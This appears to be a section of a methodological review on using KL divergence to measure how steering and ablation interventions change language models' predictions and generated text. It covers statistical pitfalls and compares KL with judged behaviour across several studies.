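### Ratios and skewed values

Papers often report that an intervention has a multiple of a control's KL, such as twice as much. The safest way to estimate the standard error of this ratio is to resample prompts repeatedly, each time recomputing both averages on the same resampled prompts and dividing one by the other. Suppose the averages are 0.20 and 0.10 nats, and each has a standard error of 11.3% of its value. If the two averages have a correlation of 0.9 over repeated samples of prompts, the ratio of 2 has a standard error of about 0.10. Resampling the two conditions separately ignores this correlation and gives a standard error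 of about 0.32.

Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, since dividing by a value near zero can produce almost any result. This rule is too weak for KL because an average KL is never negative, so its interval will nearly always exclude zero even if the control did almost nothing. When the control's KL is tiny, the difference in nats is more informative than the ratio.

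The same property makes it pointless to test whether a KL is greater than zero, because any change to the distribution makes it positive. Nadaf requires that a headline statistic can be positive or negative, so that the data can contradict the hypothesis. The KL of an intervention minus the KL of its control meets this requirement. Nadaf's test for paired differences flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random, 10,000 times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test does not assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that positive and negative differences would be equally likely if the conditions did not differ.

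KL values are often skewed, with many near zero and a few very large, which can make intervals from both the standard formula and the bootstrap misleading. The intervention described earlier shifts 1 prompt in 100 by 2 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. If a sample of 100 prompts contains one affected prompt, the mean KL is 0.02 nats and the standard error is also 0.02. The standard 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, although KL cannot be negative. The bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.06, which avoids negative values, but its upper end is still too low. One affected prompt in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.4%, which would mean an average KL of 0.11 nats.

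Reporting the share of prompts whose KL exceeds a threshold, with an exact confidence interval for that share, shows this uncertainty. Another common approach is to average the logarithms of the KLs, which reduces the skew but measures a different quantity. For three prompts with KLs of 0.001, 0.01 and 1 nat, the ordinary mean is 0.34 nats, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.02 nats. Estimating the total disturbance across many texts requires the ordinary mean.

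### Stopping early

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop once the difference seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance, and repeated checking makes a convincing result more likely to appear by chance. Asiaee addresses this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then check after every run and stop at any time.

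The simplest version needs about 4,600 tests to guarantee a margin of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the number of tests is fixed in advance. A version that adapts to the observed variance reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments, which included circuits in GPT-2 small. Both versions need a score with a known upper limit, so they would work with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but not with KL.

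### Directions chosen on the test prompts

When a researcher picks a direction because it has the highest average KL on a set of prompts, that average is biased upward, and a cluster bootstrap over the same prompts, run only for that direction, does not remove the bias. Suppose the researcher picks the direction with the highest average KL over the 20 prompts from the 50 in the worked example. The directions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the remainder adds an error of 0.05/√20 = 0.011 to each measured average. The largest of the 50 measured averages is likely to be about 0.052 nats above their mean, and about 0.012 of that is due to chance and would disappear on new prompts. If the directions did not differ at all, the selected one would still appear to be about 0.025 nats above average.

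The remedy is to choose the intervention on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this for steering vectors that affect whether a model proposes harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They divided 108 scenarios into four sets: 35 to fit the vector, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept related requests in the same set, along with their translations and repeated answers.

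Bonás and colleagues tested 800 responses per condition, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four sampling seeds each. They compared steered and unsteered responses with the same scenario, language, instructions and seed, and resampled whole families of related scenarios 10,000 times. A vector fitted on five languages reduced harmful calls in Llama 3.1 8B by 22 percentage points in Arabic, which they had not used for fitting or tuning.

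Their intervals hold the fitted vector fixed, so they do not show how much the result would change with a vector fitted on 35 other scenarios. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a study of steering against social bias, acknowledges the same limit in its intervals, which resample only the test items and so cover uncertainty from the evaluation sample but not from the direction. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates a detector of attacks on computer-using agents, resamples 20 whole task runs and notes that its interval leaves out, among other things, uncertainty from the choice of training data and from training the detector.

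To include the uncertainty of the fitted vector, the analyst has to refit the vector on each resample. Méloux and colleagues did the equivalent for circuits, rerunning the entire search on each of 100 resampled datasets. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, well below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. An interval computed for one fixed circuit would not have shown this instability.

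## From one token to generated text

Average next-token KL, even when measured precisely, describes single predictions, but people who use a steered model read whole answers. The shifts at single tokens add up over a text according to an exact rule. Experiments that measured KL and also generated text from the model provide evidence on whether a larger total means a bigger change in the model's behaviour.

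### The KL between whole texts

Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the base run and the perturbed run write the text y, a sequence of T tokens. Each is a product of T next-token probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it. The KL between the two distributions over texts then splits up in four steps:

1. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ln( p(y)/q(y) ) is a sum of T terms, one per token.
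2. KL(base || perturbed) averages this sum over texts that the base run writes. Term t depends only on the first t tokens, so the later tokens have no effect on its average.
3. Hold the prefix fixed, meaning the tokens before position t. Averaging term t over the next token gives the next-token KL at that position.
4. Averaging over the prefixes that the base run writes, and adding up the positions, gives the KL between the texts.

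The result is the chain rule:

KL(base texts || perturbed texts) = Σₜ E_base[ KLₜ(base || perturbed) ]

Here KLₜ is the next-token KL at position t, and E_base is the average over prefixes from the base run. The prefixes always come from the run that is listed first in the KL. Entesari and colleagues prove the rule with the steered run first, so their prefixes come from the steered model.

If the next-token KL averages 0.05 nats over a 200-token answer, the KL for the whole answer is 10 nats. A typical answer from the base run is then about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the base run as under the perturbed run. If the 10 nats come from many small shifts, someone who can compute both probabilities could correctly identify which run wrote an answer about 99% of the time. A human reader might notice nothing, because the evidence can consist of 200 slight preferences between near-synonyms.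 Multiplying the first-token KL by the answer's length will often overestimate the total, since KL tends to peak early in a response.

The rule assumes that both runs sample from their full distributions. Under greedy decoding, each run always produces the same text, so the KL between their text distributions is zero if the two texts match and infinite if they differ.

The total KL from the chain rule also limits how much behaviour can change. If a judge labels each answer using only its text, for example as a refusal or not, then by the data-processing inequality the KL between the two runs' labels can't exceed the KL between their texts. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total KL is 0.02 nats, no label's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. Over 200 tokens, that allows an average of 0.0001 nats per token. Azizi and colleagues chose a budget of 0.001 nats per token for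 their steering, which would add up to 0.2 nats over the same length and allow a change of up to 32 points. This limit is therefore useful only at much smaller KLs than most steering produces.

### Prefixes that only the perturbed run reaches

Teacher forcing on the base run's text estimates KL(base ‖ perturbed). This KL gives very little weight to texts that the perturbed run writes often and the base run almost never writes, but a change in behaviour may show up mainly in those texts.

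Suppose the base run opens its answer with "Sure" 99% of the time and with "Actually" 1% of the time, and the intervention changes these figures to 90% and 10%. After "Sure", the two runs make identical predictions for every later token. After "Actually", the KL divergence between their predictions is 1 nat in either direction at each of the next 50 tokens.

| Order of the KL | Who writes the prefixes | First token | Later tokens | Total |
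|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base first | Base run | 0.07 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Perturbed first | Base run | 0.14 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Perturbed first | Perturbed run | 0.14 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 5.14 |

One in ten of the perturbed run's answers follows the branch where the two runs disagree, but only the last row weights that branch at this rate. The totals in the other two rows are about eight or nine times smaller.

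The middle row corresponds to the measure Entesari and colleagues use to check their steering. They generate text with the unsteered model, compute KL(steered ‖ unsteered) at each token, and add up the values. They point out that this sum differs from the KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts, because it misses part of how steering changes which prefixes the model reaches.

For weak interventions, the choice of prefixes matters little. The probability of each prefix changes roughly in proportion to the strength α, and the per-token KLs are proportional to α², so using the wrong prefixes causes an error proportional to α³. Entesari and colleagues prove a related result for vectors added just before the unembedding. Their error bounds grow with the number of steered tokens, so the approximation is less reliable for long answers.

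They also compare the summed KL with the quality of the answers. They steered LFM2.5-1.2B, a small chat model, on 100 prompts. Each method adjusted its steering vectors to raise the score from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. The reward below is for the best answer found during that search. Their own method, MISVO, penalises an approximation of the KL that holds for small changes. AISP, an earlier method, weights random perturbations by the reward they produce.

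| Method | Best reward | KL summed over base-run text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – |
| Penalty on the KL itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The answers had at most 512 tokens, so 47.5 nats is at least 0.09 nats per token and 303.9 is at least 0.59. The reward does not rise or fall steadily with KL, but the reward is for the best answer from the whole search, while the KL is for the final steering vectors. The same reward model guided the search and graded the results.

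Simple measures of text quality did not reflect the difference in KL either. On 500 prompts, MISVO and AISP scored almost the same for avoiding repetition (0.719 and 0.726) and for staying close to the topic of the prompt (0.654 and 0.663), although AISP's summed KL was more than six times as large as MISVO's in the smaller test. Entesari and colleagues warn that neither score shows that the steered model is still close to the original.

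### Guda's comparison of KL with generated text

The most detailed comparison comes from Guda, who tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda divides the residual stream into four parts at right angles to each other:

- P is a single direction, the unembedding vector of the model's top next token.
- D contains up to 12 directions along which the vectors of different prompts vary most, once P is removed.
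- S contains the next 4 to 16 such directions.
- F is everything else, which is more than 99% of the dimensions.

For the KL test, Guda changed one part at a layer about an eighth of the way through the model, for one forward pass, on 40 prompts that ask for a one-word answer. Averaged over the ten models, randomly rotating D gave a KL of 0.052 nats and halving F gave 0.047, the two near-equal values mentioned earlier. Rotating S gave 0.038. The standard errors across models are between 0.018 and 0.032, so these averages are too uncertain to rank. Shuffling F, which permutes its coordinates and flips their signs at random while keeping its length, gave 2.846 nats, with a range of 1.0 to 7.2 across models.

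Guda then applied the two changes to F at about the same depth, again for a single forward pass, and had the models generate 64 more tokens with greedy decoding. Each intervention produced 840 outputs from 84 prompts, which included stories, code, mathematics and several languages. A program sorted each output by comparing it with the unmodified model's text.

| Outcome | F shuffled (2.846 nats) | F halved (0.047 nats) |
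|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 6.1% | 38.8% |
| Minor reframe | 74.0% | 50.6% |
| Change of mode or stance | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Topic drift | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Failure (repetitive or incoherent text, or a switch of language) | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The KL was a good guide to how often and how soon the text changed, but not to how often the changed outputs failed. Shuffling F gave a KL sixty times as large as halving it did, and changed the first token in 64.8% of outputs, against 12.4% for halving. Among the outputs that changed at all, the share of failures was almost the same, at 2.7% for shuffling and 2.5% for halving.

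Most of the changes were harmless. When Guda shuffled F at a later layer of Gemma 9B for a prompt about waking up sick, the model still expressed sympathy and listed ways to help, but it began with "Drat!" and listed different items. More rarely, the model switched languages, as when Gemma 27B responded in English to the opening of a story in Chinese.

The labels also contain errors. An early version of the sorting program used spaces to count words, so it labeled fluent Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, as fragments. Correcting this moved 98 of the 1,680 outputs out of the failure category and cut the overall failure rate from 7.9% to 2.0%.

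### Similar KL, different behaviour

D and S had similar KLs in the single-pass test, but they behaved differently when Guda rotated them at every generated token. The generation test used 80 story openings and a layer about 70% of the way through the model. Each label describes how an output compares with the unmodified model's text, and the control is a rotation of 12 random directions.

| Result | D rotated | S rotated | Random directions rotated |
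|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass KL at the early layer | 0.052 | 0.038 | – |
| Mean position of the first different token | 1.17 | 5.63 | – |
| Different from the first token on | 64.0% | 28.2% | – |
| Essentially the same answer | 1.7% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| Same kind of answer, different content | 49.9% | 77.1% | 29.2% |
| Different kind of answer (frame shift) | 42.3% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Failure | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

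D changed the text earlier than S on average in all ten models. Positions start at 0 for the first generated token and exclude runs that matched the unmodified text throughout. The median position was 0 for D and 3 for S, reflecting a skew that the means don't show.

In one case, Llama 8B was prompted to continue a passage about consciousness and complex systems. With D rotated, it did not continue the passage and instead output a message to the user that the question seemed incomplete. With S rotated, its output matched the original continuation for 25 tokens and then discussed the "hard problem" of consciousness, which was not in the original.

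The labels could be too lenient, since a rater might call almost any fluent text coherent, but they gave a 92.3% failure rate when Guda rotated the directions along which F changes from one token to the next. Guda's percentages for D and S are based on 577 and 680 of the 800 outputs, respectively. Over all 800, frame shifts make up 30.5% for D and 7.5% for S.

The contrast between similar KLs and different behaviour is only suggestive, because the two tests differed in almost every respect:

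| | KL test | Generation test for D and S |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | About 12% of the way through | About 70% of the way through |
| Prompts | 40 questions with one-word answers | 80 story openings |
| Duration | One forward pass | Every generated token |
| Size of D and S | About 4 and 10 directions | 12 and 16 directions |

In the generation test, rotating D changed the first token in 64% of outputs, and rotating S changed it in 28%. The model has read only the prompt when it predicts the first token, so next-token KL measured at the same layer and on the same prompts would probably also have been larger for D. But it could not have shown that D's changes more often altered the kind of answer.

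The two tests on F are easier to compare because Guda used a single pass and almost the same layer in both, so they differed mainly in their prompts.

### How later layers repair a change

Depth probably explains much of the mismatch. Guda tracked, across layers, the angle between the D component and its original direction. At the early layer, the random rotation turned the component by 102° on average. By the second-to-last layer, the angle was 1.8° to 4.7° in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the network's blocks, and 0.2° to 1.7° in the seven other models. Later layers had largely restored the original direction, so the KL measured only what was left of the change.

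The repair depended on the prompts too. On the more varied set, GPT-OSS 120B still had a deviation of about 30° near the output.

A small final angle may mean that later layers actively cancelled the change, or that they wrote so much into the same directions that the change became negligible by comparison. Guda's angles do not show which happened. If the change stayed the same size throughout, the component in those directions would have had to grow by a factor of about 50 to 460 to produce the angles in the seven models. Growth may be plausible at the lower end of that range, but active cancellation seems a better explanation for the smallest angles.

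The tests on F also fit the idea that a change made earlier in the network has more chance to be absorbed. Moving the one-time shuffle from 12% to 70% depth raised the share of outputs that changed at the first token from 64.8% to 83.3%, and the same move for halving F raised it from 12.4% to 28.5%. But the share of texts that stayed identical also rose slightly for both, so a change made deeper in the network was more likely to alter the first token but no more likely to alter the text at all.

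In the tests on D and S, Guda switched to rotating at a later layer and at every token, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. Anyone using KL to predict the effect of steering should measure it at the layer to be steered, with the intervention applied at the same tokens.

### Errors in both directions

An intervention with a small KL can still change the generated text, because a small shift in probabilities may change the top token when the base run's top tokens are nearly tied. Under greedy decoding, the rest of the answer then continues from different text. If each token has a 2% chance of changing, 73% of 64-token answers will differ somewhere. Halving F, which gave a KL of 0.047 nats, left only 39% of the texts identical. Whether the change matters depends on which tokens are swapped. Two ways to begin a sympathetic reply lead to similar answers, but complying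 and refusing do not.

An intervention can produce a large KL without changing the meaning of the text, as in the earlier swap of "big" and "large". If a model begins its apologies with "I'm sorry" 95% of the time and "Sorry" 5% of the time, and an intervention swaps these probabilities, the KL is 2.65 nats. That is close to the average Guda measured for shuffling F. The KL would be the same if the two openings were a refusal and an agreement.

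Evidence from judged behaviour supports the same conclusion. When Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering, they limited its strength so that the generated text's perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and at least 30% of the text's content was unique. A 20% rise in perplexity is 0.18 nats per token, which could total 36 nats over 200 tokens. The widespread side effects described earlier all occurred within these limits.

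Perplexity is closely related to KL but not identical to it. When the steered distribution is the first argument of the KL, the KL per token equals the unsteered model's average loss on the steered text minus the entropy of the steered model's predictions. A limit on perplexity therefore excludes text to which the unsteered model assigns very low probability, but it still allows fluent answers that are more cautious, shorter or more eager than the unsteered model's.

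Behaviour also varies at a fixed KL. When Sadeghi and Becker matched a steering vector and a random direction on KL, the steering vector made the models admit ignorance far more often. Matching on KL made the comparison fair, but KL could not have predicted the difference in behaviour.

### Studies that report both measures

Few studies report KL and behaviour for the same interventions, and those that do mostly compare only a few conditions. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) use KL as a direct measure of "behaviour divergence". They ranked attention heads by synergy, the information a head carries only in combination with other heads, and switched them off one after another. Switching off the most synergistic heads first produced a larger KL than switching heads off in random order. They found the same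 pattern when they switched off experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model.

They also added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the least synergistic ones. KL and accuracy agreed about which parts of the model matter more. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads in the KL test and added noise in the accuracy test, so the interventions were different. The agreement also concerns large damage, which should change almost any measure.

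None of these studies estimates how well KL predicts changes in judged behaviour. A direct test would take many interventions, compute the KL at the same layer and tokens that the steering uses, judge answers generated from the same prompts, and correlate KL with the change in behaviour. It would need directions that affect different behaviours, because increasing the strength of a single steering vector would raise both KL and the behaviour, making a high correlation almost automatic.

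### Measures of the generated text and their costs

The measure based on generated text that takes the least compute is the position of the first token where the two runs' answers differ. It needs one greedy answer from each run and no judge. The two runs still share the same prefix at that token, so the KL there compares their predictions for the same context. But the position doesn't show how the answers differ, so a change to "Drat! I'm sorry" counts as much as a change to a refusal at the same position.

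It also has technical problems. Greedy decoding can flip when two tokens are nearly tied, so the exact positions depend on numerical precision, as Guda notes. Identical texts have no first difference, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Halving F at the later layer changed the first token in 28.5% of all outputs, or 54.3% of the outputs that changed at all.

Labels for the answers give more information. Guda's four categories distinguish a change of content from a change in the kind of answer, which no distance between distributions can do. But someone has to produce and check the labels. For the tests on D and S, Guda checked the labels of 15 outputs, and 14 agreed.

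Task benchmarks don't require this judgement. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) steers the queries in attention heads instead of the residual stream, and measures side effects by the loss of performance on reasoning and retrieval tasks. Ordinary steering moved attention away from the few tokens that the model relied on. Removing the part of the steering vector that caused this shift reduced the performance loss by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. A drop in maths accuracy is easier to interpret than a KL divergence, but benchmarks detect only damage to the skills they test.

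The broadest alternative is the side-effect matrix of Ong and colleagues, in which each row is a behaviour they steer and each column one of the 67 behaviours they measure. An entry takes three steps:

1. Steer towards the row's behaviour at five strengths and generate four answers at each strength, for each of 96 prompts.
2. Have a judge model score every answer on the column's behaviour, and fit a line to the scores against the strength for each prompt.
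3. Average the slopes over the prompts, and multiply by the range of strengths to get the total change in score.

This takes 1,920 answers for each steered behaviour and about 128,000 for each model. With 67 scores per answer, the judge must produce about 8.6 million scores. Ong and colleagues report 12 to 17 GPU-hours of generation and about 18 GPU-hours of judging for each of the six prompt sets, or roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model. Computing the next-token KL for the same directions, strengths and prompts would take about 32,000 forward passes and would not require a judge.

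Unlike KL, the matrix shows the sign of each effect. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. The matrix also shows that many side effects share a cause. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix.

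The scores depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with human ratings was weaker. One of the paper's authors, without seeing the judge's scores, corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for examples of 15 behaviours. These ratings reached the target agreement of 0.70 with the judge for only four behaviours.

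Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering. From fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers per model, they fitted a detector for each behaviour and a linear map from changes at the steered layer to changes at a later one. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast direction was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Forecasting takes far less compute than measuring the full matrix, but it is too inaccurate to replace checking the generated text.

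| Measure | What it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token KL | One forward pass per text and intervention, plus the base run | Whether the shift changes the meaning |
| First different token | One greedy answer from each run | How the answers differ |
| Labelled answers | Generated text and a reliable judge | Anything without a label |
| Task benchmarks | Questions with known answers | Untested skills, tone and safety |
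| Side-effect matrix | About 128,000 answers and 8.6 million scores per model | Behaviours and prompts outside the design |

### The case for KL

Defenders of KL can accept all these limits and still prefer it for a first look, because it needs no list of behaviours and no judge whose errors could affect the result. It also takes so little compute that researchers can test many more directions, layers and strengths than they could with generated answers.

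KL is also useful for rejecting interventions, though not for approving them. In the comparison by Entesari and colleagues, AISP had the largest summed KL, at 304 nats. Its best answer scored 9.28, close to the 9.31 of unpenalised steering, but the average reward of its answers fell in the later rounds of the search. Entesari and colleagues consider this fall consistent with oversteering, though not proof of it. The high KL would have been a reason to examine AISP more closely despite its best score.

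However, a veto based on a single threshold for the average KL would reject too many interventions. Guda's shuffling of F exceeded any threshold a steering study is likely to choose, yet 97.5% of its outputs were not failures. A more selective test measures the KL at positions where the base run gives one token almost all the probability, such as the second half of a word or a closing bracket, because a swap of synonyms can't explain a large KL there. If the base run gives the right token a probability of 0.999 and the perturbed run gives it 0.5, the KL is 0.69 nats, and the model can no longer spell reliably.

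Repetition needs a separate check because once a text has begun to loop, both runs can predict the next repeat, so the KL along the loop may be small. Ong and colleagues used a limit on unique content, which detects looping directly.

Birardi and Paulo used the KL curve to guide their search for an intervention strength that worked, but counted a swap as successful only if the model's continuation contained the new answer. KL could help to find the strength at which the output changed, but it could not show whether the output had changed to the right answer. For US state capitals, 72.8% of 2,450 swaps succeeded. Random features, matched in number and layer and given the same search over strengths, succeeded on 0.7%.
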